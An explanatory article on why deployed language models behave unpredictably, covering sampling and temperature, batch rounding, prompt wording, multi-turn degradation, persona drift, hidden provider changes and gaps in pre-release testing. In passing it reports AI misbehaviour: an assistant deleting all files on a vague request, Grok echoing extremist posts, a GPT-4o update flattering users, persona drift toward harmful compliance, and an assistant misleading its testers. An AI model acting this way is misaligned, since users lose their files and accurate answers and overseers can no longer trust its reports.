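# Unpredictable behaviour and unforeseen side effects of deployed large language models

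## What does it mean to call a language model unpredictable, or to use it for something it was not designed for?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text is likely to continue, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. The trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions, write software and hold a conversation, and companies sell such models in products like ChatGPT and Claude. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives.

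A language model is deployed when it is used where its output affects people or systems outside a test. People often complain that deployed models are unpredictable, and that they are used for things nobody designed them to do. Both complaints are vague, because "unpredictable" covers at least three problems with different causes, and "designed" doesn't quite fit a program that learned most of its abilities from general text.

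### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the reply is complete.

Suppose someone asks a model for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model might give "Dear" a 60 per cent probability as the first word and "Hi" 30 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of alternatives. If it picks "Hi", it computes every later probability from a text that begins with "Hi", and the whole message will probably be more casual. Small uncertainties like this compound over a long text. If the most likely token had a 95 per cent chance at each of 100 steps, the model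 would choose it every time in only about one draft in 170 (0.95 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.006). Most of the other drafts would differ in ways that wouldn't matter to the user.

The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably give helpful answers. It may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples, such as conversations, and then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum.

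A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a recipe app whose developer has told the model to give cooking advice. When a user asks for the sports news, the assistant should steer back to food. The same model would talk about sport if it had other instructions, and the user may never learn that the instructions exist.

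An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can take a series of actions. The model writes a request to a tool, software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again to produce the next step. A person can read a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone has read it.

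### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The boiler email is enough to separate them.

A tenant asks a language model to draft the same email on Monday and on Tuesday. Monday's draft is polite, but Tuesday's threatens to withhold the rent. Only the output is unpredictable here, since the developer knows the model can write such emails and one stiff email has little wider effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs on identical or similar inputs among the failings of current systems. Behavioural variance is a broader term for how widely a model's behaviour ranges across repeated runs, rewordings of a request and changes of situation.

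Now suppose the model gives the same answer every time. The tenant pastes in the lease, and on every run the reply correctly identifies a clause that local housing law forbids. Nobody at the company ever tested the model on tenancy law. Its behaviour is as steady as a pocket calculator's, yet the maker could not have said in advance what it can do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, treat this as the normal condition of such models. Because a model accepts any input on any subject, whole areas of competence can stay hidden until somebody happens to type the request that brings them out, and the people who built it may be unaware of most of what it can do. (They also point to skills that appear abruptly as developers build larger models, even while average performance improves smoothly.)

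Finally, suppose the model behaves consistently and its maker has spent months testing it on letters to landlords. Two hundred thousand tenants send the letter. Letting agents are swamped by near-identical complaints and begin to filter them out, so a tenant with a gas leak waits with everyone else. The harm comes from the number of users and how other people respond to them, even though no single output was wrong or surprising. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 2019 post that accompanied the full version of an early language model, OpenAI acknowledged a related limit on its foresight, saying that it could not be aware of all threats.

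These surprises require different methods to find. Sending one request fifty times exposes variation between runs, but it won't reveal a skill that nobody thought to ask about, though broad, exploratory testing might. Neither method helps much in anticipating the letting agents' reaction, because both test the model and not the agents.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does those things, and how bad its failures are. A model that writes a legally sound letter in three out of ten attempts can do the task, but not reliably.

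*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical definition, due to Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By that standard, a model that succeeds at legal letters three times in ten cannot write them. The disagreement matters in practice because, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the foundations of AI testing, argues, evaluators routinely treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what they mean by the word. The looser definition has the advantage of separating whether a model can do a task from how reliably it does it. A product demonstration can establish that a model can do a task, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use or what happens when it fails.

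Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divided reliability into four parts, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a date format changes or a user rewords the request.
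- Predictability, in their narrower use of the word, is whether its stated confidence matches its results, so that answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.
- Safety, also in a narrow sense, is how often it breaks constraints such as a ban on destructive operations, and how much damage follows.

Their measure of consistent outcomes can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. For each task they estimate the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The value is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80 per cent of runs. A steady agent that completes the same 80 of 100 tasks every time and always fails the other 20 scores 1, while an erratic agent with an 80 per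 cent chance on every task scores 0.36. A business can avoid using the steady agent for the 20 tasks it fails, but somebody has to check all of the erratic agent's work.

Rabanser and colleagues call all four parts independent of raw capability, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be reliable within its limits. On this measure, however, a high success rate limits how low the score can go. An agent that succeeds on 95 per cent of runs scores at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed, whereas one that succeeds on 50 per cent can score anywhere from 0 to 1. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1 per cent. Engineers call the risk from rare but very harmful outcomes tail risk.

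### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a technical account of side effects in its discussion of accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had one task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful results that nobody expected. In its example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so knocking over the vase is the better route if it saves even a second. The designer never wanted the vase broken, but in effect declared that vases do not matter by leaving them out of the objective.

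Subtracting points when a robot breaks a vase does not discourage it from shorting an electrical socket or damaging a wall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned the problem into a small puzzle game for testing software, calls exhaustive lists of prohibitions laborious and brittle. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising change itself. A designer could subtract from the reward the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), but the robot would then also resist changes that people make. Comparing the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing works better, but this can fail when the robot is carrying something heavy and doing nothing would mean dropping it.

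They expected side effects to be bad on average, because a room that people live in reflects what they want, and a disturbance is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. But a side effect does not have to be harmful. They wrote that designers really care about avoiding harm to others, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

The everyday sense of "side effect" is wider. It covers any consequence of a model's use that was not part of the maker's or user's goal, and it doesn't require a reward function. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Like the robot's reward, the request specifies one thing and leaves out the rest of the computer. The everyday sense also includes effects on people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence suggesting that reliance on AI tools can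 weaken critical thinking, which can happen even when the model does exactly what the user asked.

OpenAI broadens the term "side effects" in another way. Its list includes buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and even the time and money spent generating text. Some of these may be exactly what the user asked for. This usage is closer to that of programmers, who call any change that code makes outside itself a side effect. It suits agents, whose actions OpenAI wants to be proportionate to the task and, where possible, easy to reverse.

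### What a model is "designed for"

The claim that a maker designed a model for a task could mean that the maker trained the model to do it, tested the model on it, or said the model was for it. These mostly coincide for a lift or a kettle, but the maker of a language model often does one without the others.

The task a language model was trained on tells us almost nothing about what it was designed for. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to guess the next word, according to *GPT-2*, a description by Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model for download. Hardly anyone wants next words guessed for their own sake. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who built GPT-2, found that it could also answer questions about a document. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems on a reading test without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples written for that test. In post-training, developers train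 assistants to follow instructions, which is a little closer to how people use them, but almost any use can count as following instructions.

Testing is a better guide to what the developer knows, but it covers only some of the inputs a system will receive. Users make requests from every field, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers may release a system without knowing how it behaves on inputs they never tried.

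That leaves what the maker says about a model's intended use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard place to state this, called a model card. This record of one or two pages accompanies a released model and sets out who made it, how well it performs for different groups of people, and which uses and users its maker had in mind. Under "out-of-scope uses", the maker names contexts in which people might be tempted to apply the model but should not. This entry was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. The sample restrictions are precise, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" or use on black-and-white images only.

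Mitchell and colleagues worked through two cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. These cards could be specific because the models were narrow. The maker of a smile detector can list the few things people might mistake it for. In its card for GPT-2, which Hugging Face quotes, OpenAI had to make a broader exclusion. It did not support any use that requires the text to be true, because models of this kind do not distinguish fact from fiction. The same exclusion would rule out using a present-day assistant for tutoring, search or legal research.

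Other makers of open models have written even broader entries. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that makers exclude a use either because they did not build the model for it or because they judge the stakes too high. The card for Falcon-180B lists production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope, so the same task can be in or out of scope depending on how careful the user has been. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) provides a template that also includes misuse in this entry, grouping honest mistakes with deliberate abuse.

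A system's intended purpose is the use its maker designed, tested and described it for, though legislators have written their own definitions. Any other use is unintended, whether harmless, beneficial or harmful. A product's purpose can be much narrower than the abilities of the model inside it. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players could still get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs, because the model kept its other abilities.

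Some of the most valued uses of language models were unplanned, and programming is the usual example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to generate code. It solved 0 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of whether the finished code works. GPT-3's unplanned ability led to Codex, a model given further training on public code, which solved 28.8 per cent. The use was not entirely unforeseen, however. OpenAI's model card for GPT-2, as reproduced in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, named researchers as the main intended users but listed code autocompletion among the likely secondary uses.

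## Why does the same model behave differently from one occasion to the next?

A tenant who asks a model to write an email about her boiler may get a polite one on Monday and a threatening one on Tuesday, and she cannot tell why. The software may have picked a different word by chance, or rounded a number differently on a busier server. She may have phrased the request slightly differently, or made it at the end of a long conversation. The company running the model may also have changed something overnight. These causes work in different ways, and fixing one often does nothing about the others.

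### Chance in the choice of words

Before a model has probabilities, it has scores. It computes one number for every token that could come next, and a formula called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and exp means raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. The sum underneath runs over all the tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set.

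Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score:

| Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the weakest token's chance from about one in 11 to one in 63. Temperature changes how far the most likely token is ahead, but not the order of the tokens. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random.

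Temperature may affect short answers less than people expect. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to name the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. It chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 per cent of replies at a temperature of 0.8 and 82 per cent at 2.0, and *Abbey Road* in all the rest. The difference is four replies out of 50, which could easily be luck. A one-line answer has few places where it could turn out differently, since the album more or less follows once the model has written "Pink Floyd", while an email to a landlord has hundreds.

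### Rounding errors on a busy server

On a shared server, the same request often produces different text even at temperature zero, when the output should be identical every time. This happens because of differences in the arithmetic.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. A machine that kept only three would add 1,230 and 23.4 and record 1,250, losing the remaining 3.4. Losses like this make the order of a calculation matter. A real computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, reports that adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny, when the total should have been exactly zero.

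A graphics chip has many cores working at once, and nobody can predict which will finish first, but running a language model seldom involves any operation whose result depends on that order. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical results every time. Horace He therefore argues that the many engineers who blame the chips when a server adds the same numbers in a different order are mostly wrong.

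The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary. To keep the chip busy, the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. The rounding in the calculations behind the tenant's email therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although nothing they write leaks into her reply. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes another widely used program for serving models, likewise identifies changing batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

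These tiny differences can change a reply only when the two most probable next tokens are almost equally probable, but a long text contains many such near ties. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

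Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But as with "Dear" and "Hi" in the boiler email, the eight replies then continued from a different text and reached different near ties. After 1,000 tokens there were 80 distinct replies, and the most common one had appeared only 78 times. Most of the divergence must have come after that first split, since 992 replies were still identical at that point.

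The remedy He proposes is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With that change, all 1,000 replies were identical. The software was slower, though. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, and an earlier version of the fix took 55. A bank that runs its own servers might accept the delay in order to reproduce a disputed answer exactly, but a customer who rents access to a model has to wait for the supplier to make the change. The change does not make answers more accurate.

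### Wording and layout

Two requests that mean the same thing to a person are different inputs to a model, even if they differ only by a line break. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of test questions, such as the spacing, the capital letters and the characters between a label and its content, and found that accuracy on the same questions could vary widely. Using a larger model or giving it more worked examples did not reliably remove the effect. The models they tested are now outdated, but newer tests still find that wording matters.

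Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a Gemini model to rate the risk of a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The request set out the rules, under which debt payments between 30 and 50 per cent of income mean medium risk. This borrower's payments are 40 per cent of income, so the correct rating is medium. The researchers tried five wordings of the request, 100 times each at three temperatures, and found that the share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording. Whenever the model was wrong, it rated the borrower high risk. Telling it to review the ratio before answering didn't fix this, and some attempts at clarification made the results worse.

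One of the wordings required the rating before the explanation. In some replies, the model opened with "High risk", calculated that the ratio was 40 per cent, and then corrected the rating to medium. A likely explanation is that it had to give a rating before writing out the calculation the rating depends on. All of these replies ended with the right answer, but a program that took only the first line would have turned some borrowers away.

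Rewording an instruction can change how well a model performs, even when the content stays the same. As part of a larger experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) restated instructions from well-known tests as bullet points with the same content. Across 15 models, scores on the restated versions averaged 95.1 per cent of those on the originals, though three of the smaller models reached only roughly 86 to 92 per cent. Some scores on individual tasks changed more. OpenAI's o3, a strong model for its time, fell from 92.0 to 83.3 on database queries, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 45.6 to 53.3 at describing tables. It is hard to know beforehand whether a new wording will help or hurt.

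The position of an instruction can also affect the reply. In the album test, Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model in one message that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, then asked in the next message for the best album. At a temperature of 2.0, the model recommended the disliked album in 4 per cent of replies. When they put the dislike and the question in the same message, it never did so in 300 attempts. They tested only one model, but anyone who relies on a written instruction as a safeguard has reason to test it in more than one position.

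### Long conversations

People usually start with a vague request and add details as they think of them. Laban and colleagues found, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, that models handle this much worse than a single complete request.

The researchers began with complete instructions and cut each one into pieces. One instruction was an arithmetic problem that asked how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. For the snowball problem, it gave the question first, then the fact that there is a snowball fight, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and finally the melting.

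A model that answers after the fourth message will say three hours. The fifth message changes the answer to five, because eight of the 20 snowballs made each hour melt, leaving only 12. To correct itself, the model has to discard its earlier answer, which is now part of its input. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on what they wrote before. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six kinds of task when the information was split over several messages instead of given in one, and it fell for all 15 models.

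To see what kind of loss this was, they ran every instruction ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. They call the 90th percentile of the scores aptitude, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model's scores usually lie between 70 and 95. If they fall to between 40 and 65, the model has lost aptitude. If they now range from 30 to 95, its good runs are as good as before, but it has lost reliability.

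When instructions came in pieces rather than all at once, the models' aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while their unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gap between a good run and a bad one was 13 points with complete instructions and about 50 when the same instructions came in pieces.

These measures don't fully separate aptitude from unreliability, though. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 for failure and 100 for success. If a model succeeds in all ten runs with the complete instruction and in five of ten with the pieces, its aptitude stays at 100, because two successes in ten are enough to put the 90th percentile there, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. On such tasks, nearly any loss short of complete failure will count as a loss of reliability. The result shows that the models could often still do the work, but it is weaker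 evidence on whether something other than ordinary difficulty made them erratic.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also disputes the diagnosis. It attributes the failure to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, not to a lack of capability. The snowball problem fits this account well, since "three hours" is a sensible answer to a question the user hasn't finished asking. A more cautious assistant would have asked whether there was anything else. The user gets a wrong answer whichever explanation is right, but this one suggests changing how models treat incomplete requests.

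The experiment has good controls. The bullet-point versions rule out rewording as the main cause of the decline. Translation from German, where a model can translate each new piece and add it to the end, showed no comparable decline, so splitting a task across several messages does not cause the problem unless the pieces change the whole answer. In the version presented at a conference in 2026, Laban and colleagues also note that their scoring favoured the long conversations, because a model could answer after each message and they counted its best attempt.

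The study's weak point is its simulated user, who never objects to a wrong assumption and never gives up. Laban and colleagues call the work a stress test, not a direct measurement of natural dialogue, and suspect that real conversations go worse. That may be true for users who ramble, but a user who immediately points out the model's silly assumptions might get better results than the simulated one did.

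Lowering the temperature barely helps when instructions arrive in pieces. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut its unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but on instructions in pieces the figure was still 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A different token in the model's first reply can change what the user says next, and the rest of the conversation then differs, sometimes ending in a wrong answer.

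In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions, presenting the possible answers one after another instead of all together. This reduced accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30 per cent on average, and by as much as 65 per cent in some models. After first declining to answer, some models accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones. A patient who keeps suggesting diagnoses could therefore lead such a model to accept one even if it is wrong.

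All 15 models in the work by Laban and colleagues are now old. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well newer models use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 stayed on track through all three stages of the conversation for 76 of 100 items, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 got noticeably worse as the conversation went on. These results show that recent models differ a good deal in how well they handle multi-turn conversations, but the task is different, so they can't show that the earlier problem has gone away. Researchers are also training models to avoid the problem. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward a model both for answering correctly and for holding back when it doesn't yet have enough information.

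### A change of character

A long conversation can also change how a model behaves. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than any other, but the model was trained on text by and about all sorts of people and can still produce other characters. The content of the conversation changes how likely each character is.

Two lines of work have tried to observe this inside the model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when its answers displayed a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up, with its activity when they did not. The average difference gives a direction for the trait. Measuring the model's activity along that direction before it replies helps to predict how strongly the reply will display the trait. Chen and colleagues also used these directions to track changes in the model's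 character during further training, including emergent misalignment, the term for changes that follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had open models play many characters and looked for the main way the models' internal activity differed between characters. The difference ran from characters like consultants and reviewers to ghosts and mystics, with the ordinary assistant near the consultants. Conversations about programming kept the models close to the assistant's end of this range. Conversations in which a user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature tended to move the models away from that end, and models that had moved further were more likely to go along with harmful requests. Keeping the activity within its usual range reduced harmful replies and did little damage to the models' other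 abilities.

These conversations were also simulated. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that builds a companionship app on a rented model can't use it. The company can only keep conversations shorter or watch the replies for a change of tone.

### Changes the user cannot see

So far the model and the instructions behind it have stayed the same. In a commercial service, they often don't.

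In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had lowered the quality of some of Claude's replies over the preceding weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in code that picks out the most likely tokens, sometimes dropped the best one. The faults overlapped and affected different users on different machines, so some people complained of a sharp decline while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's regular tests had not revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to save capacity when demand is high.

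In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the bot, which it described as separate from the language model. According to the company, the update had restored old instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

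Both accounts come from the companies concerned, and outsiders can't check them fully. xAI also benefits from an account that clears its model. A different model given the same instructions might have refused to echo the extremists, so the instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In other cases the supplier replaces the model itself, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. These cases all look alike to users, who see a product with the same name behaving differently.

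### What a deployer can do about it

Setting the temperature to zero costs nothing and removes most of the variation in short, self-contained tasks. Removing the rest requires arithmetic that gives the same result however requests are batched, which means either accepting slower servers or finding a supplier willing to provide it. A company can also test several versions of its own instructions and keep the wording of the chosen one constant. But it can't control how customers word their requests unless it replaces the text box with a form, which loses much of the convenience that made a language model attractive.

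The best remedy for long conversations, though a crude one, is to start a new one. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then to paste the result into a new conversation. Software can do part of this by repeating all the earlier details with every message. This repetition raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached when it had the whole instruction from the start. In the later version of their paper, Laban and colleagues report that warning the model that details would arrive gradually added about one per cent.

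A deployer can guard against hidden changes by asking for a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one. This works until the supplier retires that version, and it doesn't protect against a faulty server. Alternatively, the deployer can send the same test requests every day and check whether the answers shift.

Removing variation everywhere would be a mistake. Someone who wants ten names for a café needs ten different replies. A programmer who can test code automatically may prefer a model that produces 20 varied attempts, one of which works, to one that makes the same mistake 20 times. Much of the variation is also only in the phrasing. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the best album and the reason in 20 words, the 50 replies at a temperature of 0.8 contained 27 different texts but all named the same album. A user might find this variety pleasant. The tenant wouldn't mind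 two differently worded polite emails either, but she does mind the threat about the rent.

### Describing a model by its distribution of responses

If one request can produce many answers, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in Spanish banking and insurance, propose describing a model by the whole spread of its answers to a task. Banks already test their mathematical models by changing the inputs and watching the results, and the proposal applies the same method to language models.

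A tester can run the same request many times with the same model and settings, each time in a fresh conversation, then group answers that mean the same thing and count them. An answer that appears *n*ᵢ times in *N* runs has an estimated probability of *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N*. The tester then changes one thing, such as the wording, the temperature or a detail about the user, and repeats the process.

One way to compare the two sets of results is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities:

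*D* = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The distance between two distributions of answers is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's probability. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the album test, at a temperature of 0.8, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90 per cent of the time and *Abbey Road* 10 per cent. When the user mentioned being American, the figures became 36 and 64 per cent, a distance of 0.54. Without that remark, raising the temperature, the setting people usually adjust, from 0.8 to 2.0 moved the distribution by only 0.08.

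Distance measures how much has changed, but not whether the change is bad. Musical taste may reasonably vary with nationality, but a credit rating that did so would need a very good explanation. Where some answers are clearly worse than others, the tester can assign each a cost, *C*ᵢ, and calculate the expected loss, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*C*ᵢ. Suppose the model wrongly rates a borrower as high risk in 5 per cent of runs, and each mistake costs the bank €400 in lost business. The expected loss is €20 per application, which the bank can compare with the cost of having a clerk check the ratings. The bank can also repeat the measurement after adding a safeguard to see whether it works, and every month to see whether the supplier has changed something.

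The method needs only the model's answers, so a customer can use it on a service whose internal workings are secret. It would have suited the kind of trouble Anthropic had, if the test requests happened to reach the faulty servers. However, the results depend heavily on how the tester groups the answers. In the borrower test, the replies that began with "High risk" and ended with "Medium risk" were partly wrong if the tester counted the first line and entirely right if the tester read to the end. The results also apply only to the requests and settings that the tester tried, and no tester can try every way a customer might phrase a question.

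Rare answers are the hardest to deal with. With the instruction to avoid *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 50 runs at a temperature of 2.0 produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced 11. The four extra albums were harmless, but other rare answers may not be. If a model does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.74). In a service that answers a million such requests a day, it would happen about 1,000 times daily.

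## Why do tests before release miss harms that appear afterwards?

Developers test a language model before they release it, but users still find faults within days. One reason is that a released model has so many users that some will eventually meet a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that the number of users was not the only reason, and much of the later discussion starts from their paper.

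"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes four features of large models. General performance improves smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. The inputs are open-ended, since people can type anything, and so are the outputs. Smooth improvement gives companies a reason to keep building and releasing larger models, while the other three features make it hard to know what will happen after release.

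### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power together. On a graph with logarithmic scales the fall is a straight line, so a company can train a few small models, extend the line and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. Ganguli and colleagues drew a similar line for film recommendations. From it they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to match the best specialised system, at a time when the largest comparable model had 530 billion. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years.

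Performance on a single task can improve abruptly as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have concluded that such models can't add three-digit numbers. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, when guessing would give 25, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

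Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. In their experience, sudden jumps affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

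### Requests nobody thought to test

Tests before release can miss harms because people may use a model in ways its developers didn't test. For example, players of the fantasy game AI Dungeon could steer it onto any subject. Its makers could have checked thousands of quests without learning how it would answer a question about tax.

For a more troubling example, Ganguli and colleagues chose predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, a job companies typically did not give to language models. A commercial program called COMPAS already made such predictions. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had collected the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with a record of who reoffended, and found the scores inaccurate and racially biased.

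The researchers gave the model a short description of each defendant's sex, age, charge and its seriousness, earlier convictions and any juvenile charges, then asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years. They took the wording from an earlier experiment with human volunteers. They placed 50 other cases with the correct answers, less than 1 per cent of the data, before each description. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No", and repeated this with models of different sizes, with and without the defendant's race.

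Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS. Mentioning race in the description did not significantly change accuracy, but it widened the racial gap in false positives, which are people predicted to reoffend who do not. The largest model's false positive rate was 1.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants when race was left out, and 2.21 times as high when it was included. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. But the model had lower false positive rates than COMPAS for both groups. It wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, while COMPAS wrongly flagged 45 per cent.

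Ganguli and colleagues believe no one should use language models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and they agree with critics who would keep machine learning out of such predictions altogether. They also warn that the data contain errors and that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

An accuracy of 63 per cent is poor, and the model needed 50 worked examples to reach it. But it needed no new training, and a developer checking a general-purpose assistant in 2022 had no particular reason to measure racial bias in crime prediction. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, and so did the bias in the larger models, so testers could have foreseen the harm if they had thought to look for it.

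Even a planned test can produce behaviour that the testers did not anticipate. When researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. When they asked if it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority. A test that scored only insults would miss this behaviour. Replies to the same request also vary between runs, and a tester sees only a few of them, so harmful ones can go unseen.

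### Are the sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the sudden jumps in ability a name. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extending the smaller models' results. This worried people because if addition can appear without warning, a dangerous ability might too.

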